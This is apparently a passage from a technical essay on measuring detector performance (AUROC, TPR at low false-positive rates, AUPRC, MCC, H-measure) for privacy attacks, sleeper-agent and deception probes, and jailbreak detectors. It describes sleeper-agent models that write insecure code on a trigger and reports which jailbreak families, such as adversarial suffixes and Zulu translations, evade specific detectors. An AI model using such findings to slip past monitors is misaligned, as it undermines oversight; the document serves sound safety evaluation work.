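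Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but Attack A exposes some people with certainty, while Attack B is useless in practice. AUROC also barely reflects Attack A's success. They report its AUROC as about 51%, but an attack that identifies 0.1% of members without error and guesses otherwise has an AUROC of exactly 50.05%.

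They also tested a real attack called LOSS. A model usually has a lower loss (a measure of its error) on its training examples than on new ones, so LOSS labels low-loss examples as members of the training set. On an image classifier with 25,000 training images and 25,000 others held back, LOSS was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was right every time. LOSS could therefore identify some non-members, but it could not confidently identify any members. Its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and was zero at an FPR of 0.1%.

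Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes, and optionally the TPR at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. On a linear axis 10 cm long, the FPRs from 0 to 0.1% take up a tenth of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so the range from 0.01% to 0.1% gets as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. They prefer these rates to precision and recall because the share of examples that are members may be unknown.

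According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), privacy researchers now usually assess attacks by measures such as the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

### Applying the argument to alignment

The forum post *PSA* makes the same case for detectors of misaligned AI. It discusses Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Anthropic built probes from pairs as simple as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes had AUROCs above 99%.

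Because the AUROCs were so close together, Anthropic also plotted the ROC curves for FPRs from 0 to 5%. A reader could estimate TPR at 1% FPR from these graphs but not at 0.1%, which made it hard to tell whether a new probe was better. The post therefore recommends reporting TPR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. A reply provided these TPRs and a logarithmic plot for the sleeper-agent probes.

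An AUROC of 0.99 is compatible with a wide range of detection rates at these three FPRs. The guaranteed values in this table come from the limit on FPR × miss rate.

| FPR | TPR that an AUROC of 0.99 guarantees | TPR if the scores follow equal bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.58 |

Monitors, like privacy attacks, need to limit false alarms, but they generally need a higher TPR. An attack that exposes one member in a thousand has succeeded, while a monitor that catches one act of sabotage in a thousand has almost certainly failed. A fairly low TPR could still be useful against a model that misbehaves repeatedly. If a monitor catches 10% of attempts and its misses are independent, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. More attempts don't help if it misses them all for the same reason.

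Logarithmic axes also suit privacy attacks better than alignment monitors. They spread out small TPRs and squeeze large ones together, so TPRs of 80% and 99% would look almost the same, even though the post uses that increase as an example of an important improvement. Making only the FPR axis logarithmic would show the difference more clearly.

### Jailbreak detectors on a tight budget

Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, the detector from the earlier NPV example that compares prompts with stored ones, and three others that use a language model's internals:

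- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model, with those of safe and unsafe reference prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signals related to refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe classifies the model's activations, after training on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts.

As a baseline, they used windowed perplexity, which uses only the text and flags passages that are improbable under a language model. They ran all five detectors on four small chat models and twelve families of jailbreak, including adversarial suffixes, translations into Zulu, and harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts. They set the thresholds on prompts from real users. These are the averages over the twelve families for two of the models.

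| Model | Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, 1% budget | Mean TPR, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | MTK | 0.935 | 0.125 | 0.570 |
| Llama-2 | GradSafe | 0.937 | 0.220 | 0.697 |
| Llama-2 | HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 0.079 | 0.488 |
| Llama-2 | Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.363 | 0.705 |
| Llama-2 | Perplexity | 0.574 | 0.171 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3 | MTK | 0.962 | 0.174 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3 | GradSafe | 0.947 | 0.200 | 0.646 |
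| Llama-3 | HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 0.012 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 0.416 | 0.683 |
| Llama-3 | Perplexity | 0.595 | 0.160 | 0.233 |

At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the highest mean TPR of any internal detector across the four models was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK on the same model had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. On Llama-2, perplexity had an AUROC barely better than chance, yet it caught more attacks than MTK (17.1% against 12.5%) and flagged fewer benign prompts (0.6% against 1.4%).

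This doesn't make perplexity a good general detector. On Llama-2 it caught every SAA prompt because the suffixes look like gibberish, and that family accounts for almost half of its mean TPR. The researchers also warn against using the results to rank the detectors, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect, and also GradSafe for every model except Llama-2.

Averaging over families can hide gaps as large as those that AUROC hides. The next table shows MTK's results for five families at the 5% budget.

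| Jailbreak family | Llama-2: AUROC | Llama-2: TPR | Mistral: AUROC | Mistral: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adversarial suffixes) | 0.942 | 0.114 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Zulu (translation) | 0.902 | 0.034 | 0.958 | 0.688 |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 | 0.936 | 0.925 | 0.108 |
| DrAttack (split requests) | 0.922 | 0.584 | 0.928 | 0.124 |
| JailJudge (prompts from a dataset) | 0.895 | 0.548 | 0.918 | 0.550 |

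On Llama-2, MTK has nearly the same AUROC on Zulu and JailJudge prompts, but its TPR is 16 times as high on JailJudge. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, both TPRs would be between 0.55 and 0.60. JailJudge's TPR is close to that range, but Zulu's is far lower, so Zulu scores must cluster just below the threshold. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 0.20. Excluding SAA reduces the count only to nine.

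On Llama-3, the SAA suffix kept MTK from detecting the attacks. When the researchers removed it from their 850 different requests, MTK's TPR rose from 0.7% to 96.9%.

MTK's results also depended on chance. Its random seed determines which reference prompts it stores, which attack prompts the evaluation samples, and part of the scoring model. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 seeds. Mean AUROC changed little, but TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.303, so the 1.000 in the table came from a favorable seed. In every run, TPR was below 0.20 for at least one family of 50 or more prompts. Changing only the stored prompts still made TPR for SAA on Mistral range from 0 to 1, but in general it did not cause consistently more variation than sampling different attack prompts.

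The seeds in MTK's released configuration ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Four arbitrary seeds would almost never rank so high, so AUROCs from the released configuration are probably too high. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about how the developers chose the seeds.

Deliberately changing the stored prompts could improve detection of one attack family but worsen it for others, which a developer would miss if she checked only the family she was trying to fix. Replacing 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks raised TPR for SAA on Llama-3 from 0.002 to 1.000, but lowered mean TPR for the other eleven families from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, it lowered TPR for SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and the mean for the others from 0.472 to 0.095.

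All of these attacks were published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to evade the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably get past the detectors more often. On the other hand, the study counts every attack prompt that a detector misses, even if the model would not have given a harmful answer.

### Deception probes

Low-FPR results can also make a mediocre AUROC easier to interpret. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training examples were true statements that the model was partway through, under a prompt telling it to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on two kinds of deception that were not in the training data, using 398 deceptive and 398 honest examples in total.

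AUROCs on this combined set ranged from 0.571 to 0.722. At an FPR of 1%, the probes caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the 398 deceptive examples, so the best one found only about 30. A useless probe would catch 1%. If the scores for the two classes followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.722 would correspond to a TPR of about 7%. The poor result is therefore consistent with the AUROC, but few readers would guess it from the AUROC alone. Probes on larger models may do better. Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier probe on a 70B model had an AUROC of 0.964 on one of these two test sets, where their best probe reached 0.706.

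In the same study, AUROC does hide a gap between two probes for high-stakes conversations. On test data similar to the training data, their AUROCs were 0.962 and 0.968, but their TPRs at 1% FPR were 0.398 and 0.684.

Bajwa and Poesio still chose AUROC as their main measure. They argue that ranking is what matters in monitoring, and that no single threshold suits probes whose scores are on different scales. Differing scales are a good reason to avoid accuracy at a fixed score, but TPR at a fixed FPR doesn't need a common scale, because each probe's threshold is set from its own scores on the negatives. A monitor that sends its highest-scoring examples to human reviewers needs to rank the top of the list correctly, while AUROC gives ranking mistakes equal weight wherever they occur in the list. Bajwa and Poesio sensibly report both measures in their appendix.

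### How many negatives a low FPR requires

The main drawback of this measure is noise. With 100 negatives, an FPR of 1% allows one false positive, so the threshold lies between the highest and second-highest negative scores. If either of those examples had been different, the threshold could have changed a lot. The next table shows what the true FPR might be on similar data when an evaluator sets the threshold so that exactly 1% of her negatives exceed it.

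| Negatives | False positives allowed at 1% | True FPR, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

For the same relative precision, an evaluator needs about ten times as many negatives at an FPR of 0.1% as at 1%. With fewer than 100 negatives, she can't measure TPR at 1% FPR, because a single false positive puts the FPR above 1%. Bajwa and Poesio left out TPR at 1% FPR for two test sets this small. Three of their probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on one of these sets, but that result doesn't show whether the probes would flag one honest answer in 200.

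TPR can also change abruptly near the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on SAA attacks against Llama-2, its TPR was 0.114 at a realised FPR (the rate measured on separate benign prompts) of 0.054, and 1.000 at a realised FPR of 0.076. They measured FPR on 500 benign prompts, so the two FPRs differ by only 11 false positives (27 and 38). They set a 5% threshold from about 1,000 prompts, which leaves a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points in the true FPR, so a different thousand prompts could have changed this TPR considerably. Publishing the curve around the chosen FPR lets readers see such a jump.

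Negatives are easier to collect than positives, since a company can take them from ordinary traffic. But at very low FPRs, a few wrong labels can distort the measurement. If 0.1% of the supposedly benign prompts are really jailbreaks, a good detector will give them the highest scores. Those jailbreaks will account for all the false positives that an FPR of 0.1% allows, so the threshold will be higher than the score of every truly benign prompt in the sample. The measured TPR will then be lower than the TPR at a true FPR of 0.1%. Someone has to read the highest-scoring negatives before trusting the result.

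In membership inference, examples are easy to obtain, but models take a lot of compute to train. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* states that the standard procedure is often impractical because a reasonable estimate of TPR at a low FPR would require training too many models.

### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is a compromise between the full area and a single point. It is the area under the ROC curve between two chosen FPRs, a and b:

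Partial AUROC = ∫ TPR(x) dx, for x from a to b

Here TPR(x) is the TPR at an FPR of x. Dividing the area by b − a gives the average TPR over the range. In the nine-answer example from the first section, TPR is 0.50 for FPRs up to 0.2 and 0.75 for FPRs from 0.2 to 0.4. The partial AUROC is therefore 0.10 from 0 to 0.2 and 0.25 from 0 to 0.4.

These areas are hard to interpret because their maximum depends on the range. For a range from 0 to b, a perfect detector has an area of b and a useless one has b²/2. McClish proposed a standardised version, which *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* writes as:

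Standardised partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUROC − b²/2) / (b − b²/2)]

This score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that is no better than chance. The nine-answer probe scores 0.72 for false-positive rates up to 0.2, 0.77 for rates up to 0.4, and 0.80 for the full curve.

The choice of FPR range can decide which detector scores higher. Detectors A and B from the NPV section both have an AUROC of 0.90. Over FPRs from 0 to 10%, Detector A has an average TPR of 0.81 and Detector B has 0.25. From 10% to 30%, Detector B has the higher average, 0.875 compared with 0.84. Using a single FPR instead of a range can also change the conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of CT readings made with and without the patient's clinical history. The two curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but not over the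 range from 0 to 10%. An evaluator should therefore choose the range before seeing the results.

Partial AUROC is usually less affected by an abrupt jump at one threshold, but it still needs many negatives. Over an FPR range of 0 to 1%, it uses only the highest-scoring 1% of negatives, which is five out of 500. A wider range is less noisy but includes FPRs that are too high for the user to accept.

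Another option is to count every FPR but give the low ones more weight. Researchers who detect AI-written text had already begun reporting TPR at 1% FPR, and Yang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content*, explain that two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can differ greatly in quality for the people using them. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, introduced a weighted AUROC in which the weight halves with every five percentage points of FPR:

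Weighted AUROC = ∫ TPR(x) × w(x) dx, for x from 0 to 1, with w(x) proportional to 2^(−x/0.05)

The benchmark tested seven detectors on human writing and on versions of it that language models had rephrased. For text from Qwen-7b, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.855 and Radar had 0.837, but their weighted AUROCs were 0.352 and 0.507. Radar was therefore slightly behind overall but well ahead at low false-positive rates. On Reddit posts, by contrast, Radar had a much higher AUROC than a simpler detector, but the two tied on the benchmark's final score, which combines weighted AUROC with a measure of stability.

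The weights suit a false-positive budget of around 5%. About half of the total weight falls on FPRs below 5%, but only 13% falls on FPRs below 1%, so weighted AUROC is still a poor guide for a company with a 1% budget. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.07 rather than 0.5, so weighted AUROC isn't directly comparable with ordinary AUROC.

### Testing the threshold on new data

An evaluator who chooses the threshold on her test set will get exactly the FPR she wants, but a company has to fix its threshold in advance and can't be sure that new traffic will score the same way. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) points out that AUROC can't reveal this problem, since a detector's scores can shift from one dataset to another without changing their order.

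In the nine-answer example, a threshold of 0.55 gives a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.20. Suppose that in deployment, every score is the square root of its test score. AUROC is still 0.80 and the ROC curve is identical, but the same threshold now flags three of the five honest answers instead of one. FPR rises to 0.60, while TPR stays at 0.75.

The evaluator sets the threshold on one set of negatives, so that the budgeted share of them scores above it. Keeping that threshold, she then measures the realised FPR on a separate set of negatives that resembles real traffic, and TPR on the positives. She reports both figures, because a high TPR may only mean that the detector has exceeded its FPR budget.

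Tehabsim and colleagues found that detectors can easily exceed their false-positive budget on new data. They set thresholds for a 5% budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied them to prompts written by real users. MTK's actual false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% on Llama-3 to 27.2% on Mistral. On WildChat, a second set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget.

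Small samples don't fully explain this. With 200 prompts, chance alone could push the realised FPR to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of real users' prompts, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause was that their benign reference data also came from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

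The curated threshold also made MTK appear to catch more attacks within the budget than it could. On Llama-2, MTK's mean TPR was 0.965 with the Dolly threshold, but the realised FPR was 23.6%. With a threshold set on real users' prompts, the realised FPR was 5.4% and the mean TPR fell to 0.570.

Ayoobi and colleagues tried to include this kind of stability in their benchmark, but their measure can't detect a shift in scores. For each type of text, they find the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR, record the FPR there, and calculate how much these FPRs vary. Because they choose a new threshold for each type, the result depends only on the ROC curves, so a detector would get the same result even if all its scores shifted upwards on a new type of text.

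Roberts and colleagues propose a drift score that avoids this. They apply each threshold to both datasets, measure how far TPR and FPR move, and average the movement over all thresholds. The average can reveal a shift, but it has the same drawback as AUROC for someone who will use only one threshold and needs to know the drift there.

### Detectors that clear examples

TPR at a low FPR describes how well a detector flags examples. An auditor who wants to clear a model needs the FPR at a fixed high TPR instead. She sets the threshold low enough to catch, say, 99% of positives, then measures the share of negatives the detector still flags. The lower that share, the more negatives the detector can clear.

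The two measures can give opposite answers. Detectors A and B show this clearly, if we break ties between equal scores at random.

| | A: finds a sign of deception | B: finds a sign of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| FPR at 99% TPR | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Detector B looks almost worthless when judged by TPR at 1% FPR. But at a TPR of 99%, it correctly labels 80% of honest answers as honest, and a negative result multiplies the odds of deception by about 0.012. At the same TPR, Detector A correctly labels only 5% of honest answers, and a negative result multiplies the odds by 0.20. The LOSS attack resembles Detector B because it was reliable only when it classified an image as absent from the training data.

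*A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* defines a version of partial AUROC over a range of TPRs instead of FPRs, and *pROC* can calculate both.

The noise now comes from the positives, which are usually harder to collect. With 100 positives, a TPR of 99% allows one miss, and the true miss rate at that threshold could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%, as in the table for negatives. With 20 positives, a single miss lowers TPR to 95%, so the evaluator can't measure FPR at 99% TPR.

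## Other summary scores: precision-recall area, Matthews correlation and cost-based measures

TPR at a fixed FPR describes a detector at a single threshold. Researchers who distrust AUROC but still want a single summary score often use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Statisticians have also proposed scores based on the cost of each kind of mistake. An auditor can learn less about NPV from most of these scores than their supporters suggest.

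### Precision-recall area and F1

A precision-recall curve plots precision (PPV) against recall (TPR) as the threshold moves, and AUPRC is the area under it. Evaluators usually estimate the area by taking the precision at each positive example's score and averaging. In the nine-answer example from the first section, the deceptive answers rank first, second, fourth and seventh, so:

AUPRC = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4 = 0.83

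A useless detector's AUPRC is about equal to the base rate, which is 4/9 or 0.44 here. If the test set contained ten copies of each honest answer, AUROC would still be 0.80, but AUPRC would fall to 0.59 and the base rate to 0.07. An AUPRC therefore means little unless the reader knows the class mix.

F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold, using their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × PPV × TPR / (PPV + TPR) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

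At the threshold of 0.35, the probe has three true positives, three false positives and one false negative, so F1 is 6/10, or 0.60.

The formulas for precision and recall don't include true negatives. Suppose the evaluator adds 1,000 honest answers that all score 0.05. F1 stays at 0.60 and AUPRC at 0.83, while NPV rises from 0.67 to 0.999. AUROC also rises to 0.999. Very easy negatives can't inflate AUPRC in this way, which is an advantage over AUROC. But an auditor needs the number of true negatives to calculate NPV, and switching from AUROC to AUPRC or F1 doesn't supply it.

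A reader who has the whole precision-recall curve and the test set's base rate can still calculate NPV, because together they give the TPR and FPR at each point. Reducing the curve to an area discards the operating point, as it does for the ROC curve.

An auditor who chooses a detector by AUPRC can pick the wrong one. Detectors A and B from the NPV section both have an AUROC of 0.90. When half of the answers are deceptive and we break ties at random, A has an AUPRC of 0.935 and B has 0.833. But B never clears a deceptive answer, while one in six of the answers that A clears is deceptive.

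An evaluator can instead treat honest answers as the positive class, so that precision becomes NPV and recall becomes TNR (1 − FPR). The resulting precision-recall area includes NPV, but its baseline, the score of a useless detector, is 1 − base rate. If 1% of answers are deceptive, the baseline is 0.99, which leaves little room to show that another detector is better.

### The case for precision-recall plots

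The best-known argument for precision-recall plots is Saito and Rehmsmeier's *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. One classifier had a TPR of 0.50 at an FPR of 0.16. On the balanced data, it produced 500 true positives and 160 false positives, a precision of about 75%. On the imbalanced data, the same point produced 1,600 false positives, and precision fell to about 25%. The ROC curve was the same in both cases, so a reader could easily overlook the extra false alarms.

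They also compared this classifier with another that had the same AUROC, 0.80, but ranked more positives at the very top. The second classifier had the better precision-recall curve with either class mix. We can calculate from their score distributions that at an FPR of 1%, the second catches 32% of positives and the first catches 4%. The first is far better for clearing examples, however. At a TPR of 99%, the first clears 32% of negatives and the second clears 4%. The precision-recall plot shows which classifier is better for finding positives, which was the task Saito and Rehmsmeier had in mind.

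Their example from real research is a search for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. They ran five programs on worm genome data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its AUPRC was 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of only 0.772 but the highest AUPRC, 0.106. At one threshold, MiRFinder's precision and recall were both about 25%, so a biologist who checked about 111 candidates would find about 28 of the 111 genes.

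The other four programs have low precision, and Saito and Rehmsmeier call them close to random. RNAmicro's AUPRC is still more than six times the baseline of 0.008, so its ranking contains real information, though probably too little to justify testing each candidate in a laboratory.

Mihelich, Castagnos and Dognin (2024), in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs*, derive the highest and lowest AUPRC possible for a given AUROC, and warn that the range can be wide. For example, two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.99 can have very different AUPRCs when the base rate is 1%. The probe from the NPV section that scores short stories above every deceptive answer has an AUPRC of about 0.31. A detector that ranks 99% of deceptive answers above every honest one and the remaining 1% at the bottom has an AUPRC of about 0.99.

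### How the two areas weight mistakes

Many researchers have concluded that AUPRC is simply the better measure when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They express both areas as averages over the positive examples, setting the threshold t at each positive's score in turn:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

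AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of [FPR(t) / q(t)]

Here b is the base rate and q(t) is the share of all examples that the detector flags at threshold t. The only difference that depends on the detector is the division by q(t). Because q(t) is small near the top of the ranking, a false positive there lowers AUPRC much more than one further down, while AUROC gives both equal weight.

In the nine-answer example, an honest answer ranks just above a deceptive one in two places. Swapping either pair would raise AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85.

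| Pair swapped | AUROC | AUPRC | Honest answers cleared when the probe catches every deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Honest 0.7 and deceptive 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Honest 0.4 and deceptive 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3 |

The upper swap raises AUPRC more than twice as much as the lower one, but only the lower swap lets the probe clear another honest answer without missing a deceptive one. A developer who wanted to clear more answers but used AUPRC to choose between the swaps would choose the wrong one.

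McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, and AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in choosing molecules for drug trials. But they also say that when misses do serious harm, a measure should put more weight on mistakes at low scores. AUROC weights all mistakes equally, so it suits this purpose better than AUPRC does, but still not well.

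They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. Members of such a group tend to get higher scores, so correcting mistakes among them raises AUPRC more. The researchers prove this for an extreme case. If one group's scores are accurate probabilities and positives in that group become vanishingly rare, the correction that raises AUPRC most is almost certainly in the other group.

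In a simulation, they gave two groups base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Choosing by AUPRC improved it within the 5% group but worsened it within the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the effect was mild even where the rates differed more. The effect grew with the difference in base rates (rank correlation 0.905), but this correlation is based on only eight combinations of dataset and attribute.

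The same problem could affect a company that uses one monitor for both coding agents and a chatbot. If sabotage is five times as common among the coding agents, tuning the monitor by AUPRC could improve its performance on the coding agents but worsen it on the chatbot. Reporting results separately for each kind of traffic would reveal this.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) also defend the ROC curve in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, using simulations and a real case study.

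The two sides are partly answering different questions. McDermott and colleagues focus mainly on choosing between models, and argue that misleadingly high AUROC values don't matter as long as the better model scores higher. Saito and Rehmsmeier want readers to know how many of a classifier's positive predictions will be right. Someone deciding whether to rely on a detector has a similar question, but an auditor needs to know how many of its negative predictions will be right.

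### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC uses all four counts in the confusion matrix:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is right, about 0 for guessing, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. At the threshold of 0.35, the nine-answer probe has an MCC of (6 − 3)/√360, or 0.16.

Chicco and Jurman prefer MCC to AUROC because, they say, a high MCC guarantees high values for TPR, TNR, PPV and NPV. We can check this by writing MCC in terms of the four rates. For any detector that does better than chance at its threshold:

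MCC² = (TPR + TNR − 1) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Neither factor can exceed 1, so each must be at least MCC². The first factor also can't exceed TPR or TNR, and the second can't exceed PPV or NPV, so all four rates are at least MCC². An MCC of 0.9 guarantees that each rate is at least 0.81, which supports Chicco and Jurman's claim. The guarantee weakens quickly as MCC falls, and an MCC of 0.5 guarantees only that each rate is at least 0.25.

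MCC depends on NPV, but a reader can't calculate NPV from MCC alone. The guarantee that NPV is at least 81% is also of little use for rare behaviours, because a detector that flags nothing already has an NPV well above that.

The next table shows how the scores change with the base rate for a monitor that always has a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.01.

| Base rate | PPV | NPV | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
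| 90% | 99.8% | 23.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 98.5% | 73.9% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 87.8% | 96.2% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 39.6% | 99.6% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 99.96% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The monitor is the same in every row, but its MCC ranges from 0.20 to 0.73. If one research group reported 0.68 from a balanced test set and another reported 0.20 from realistic traffic, a reader might conclude that the first group had a much better monitor. An MCC needs a stated threshold and base rate, and it isn't comparable between datasets with different class mixes.

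F1 is highest in the top row, even though 76% of the answers the monitor clears there are deceptive. MCC reflects this problem better, falling to 0.39.

A single ROC point can correspond to a wide range of MCCs. Chicco and Jurman treat this as a reason to doubt AUROC, but it is at least as much a reason to be cautious about MCC.

When the behaviour is rare, MCC also becomes less sensitive to missed cases. NPV is then close to 1 for almost any detector, and TNR is close to 1 when the FPR is low, so MCC is close to √(TPR × PPV). Suppose a company has two monitors and 1% of the examples are positive. The strict monitor is the one in the table, and the lenient one has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20.

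| | Strict monitor | Lenient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, FPR | 0.65, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Missed cases per million | 3,500 | 500 |
| False alarms per million | 9,900 | 198,000 |

The strict monitor scores much higher on F1 and MCC, but it misses seven times as many cases. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much harm a miss does, which neither formula includes.

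### Does AUROC use consistent costs?

Suppose c is the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm. If a miss is five times as costly as a false alarm, c is 5/6. The average loss per example at a given threshold is then proportional to:

Loss = c × b × (1 − TPR) + (1 − c) × (1 − b) × FPR

For each value of c, some threshold minimizes this loss. A user who doesn't know c could average the minimum loss over a range of values, giving more weight to the more likely values. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that one set of weights makes this average equal to 2b(1 − b)(1 − AUROC). Ranking detectors by AUROC is therefore the same as ranking them by average loss under those weights.

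The weights depend on the detector's own scores. Hand calls this incoherent, because the relative cost of a miss is a property of the problem and can't depend on the choice of detector. He likens it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

Detectors A and B illustrate his point. When half of the answers are deceptive, 60% of answers lack the sign that Detector A looks for, and one in six of those is deceptive. Flagging such an answer breaks even if a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, so AUROC puts 60% of its weight on that cost ratio for Detector A. For Detector B, it puts 60% of its weight on the opposite ratio, where a false alarm costs five times as much as a miss. The two detectors have the same AUROC only because the calculation weights the cost ratios differently for each.

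Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every detector:

H = 1 − L / Lmax

L is the detector's average smallest loss, and Lmax is the same average for a useless detector. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. By default, the weights follow a Beta(2,2) curve, which is proportional to c(1 − c) and so gives most weight to moderate cost ratios. With this default, Detectors A and B both score 0.70. For users who consider misses more serious, Hand suggests Beta(4,2), which gives A 0.59 and B 0.77. An auditor who chose the weights to match her concerns would therefore learn that B is better for her, which she could not have learned from AUROC. But she can't get an NPV from either score, and H also changes with the base rate.

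Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They assumed instead that a user picks an example at random and uses its score as the threshold, with every cost ratio equally likely. If the base rate is folded into the cost ratio, the expected loss is:

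Expected loss = (1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

The cost weights are now the same for every detector, so the inconsistency disappears. But the formula gives even a perfect detector a loss of 1/4, because a random threshold misclassifies many cases that a better threshold would classify correctly. Few people would choose a threshold this way, so AUROC is consistent under this defence but is not a realistic forecast of losses.

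Flach and colleagues are right that Hand's assumption is also unrealistic, because the best threshold on one dataset may be poor on the next, as happened with the jailbreak detectors whose thresholds were set on Dolly. They add that the H-measure is nearly the same as an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that Beta(2,2) is no less arbitrary than weighting every cost ratio equally. Hand himself called his default arbitrary, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) revisited it.

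Nobody in this dispute objects to interpreting AUROC as the probability that a positive scores higher than a negative. The 2012 paper also limits the charge of incoherence to cases where the decision to flag an example depends only on its own score and the threshold. A monitor that sends the top 1% of each day's examples to reviewers is not such a case, because whether it flags an example also depends on the other scores that day.

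### Net benefit and decision curves

Instead of averaging over many possible costs, a user can state her own. Medical researchers do this with net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives at an exchange rate:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p / (1 − p)

N is the total number of examples. The threshold probability, p, is the lowest probability of a positive at which the user would act. If she would accept 99 false alarms to catch one case, she should act on anything with at least a 1% chance of being positive, so p is 0.01 and each false positive subtracts 1/99 of a true positive.

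The next table applies this to the strict and lenient monitors at a base rate of 1%. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | p | Strict monitor | Lenient monitor | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 5,400 | −12,500 | −100,000 |
| 99 | 1% | 6,400 | 7,500 | 0 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 6,490 | 9,302 | 9,009 |

(Net benefit per million examples, in true positives.)

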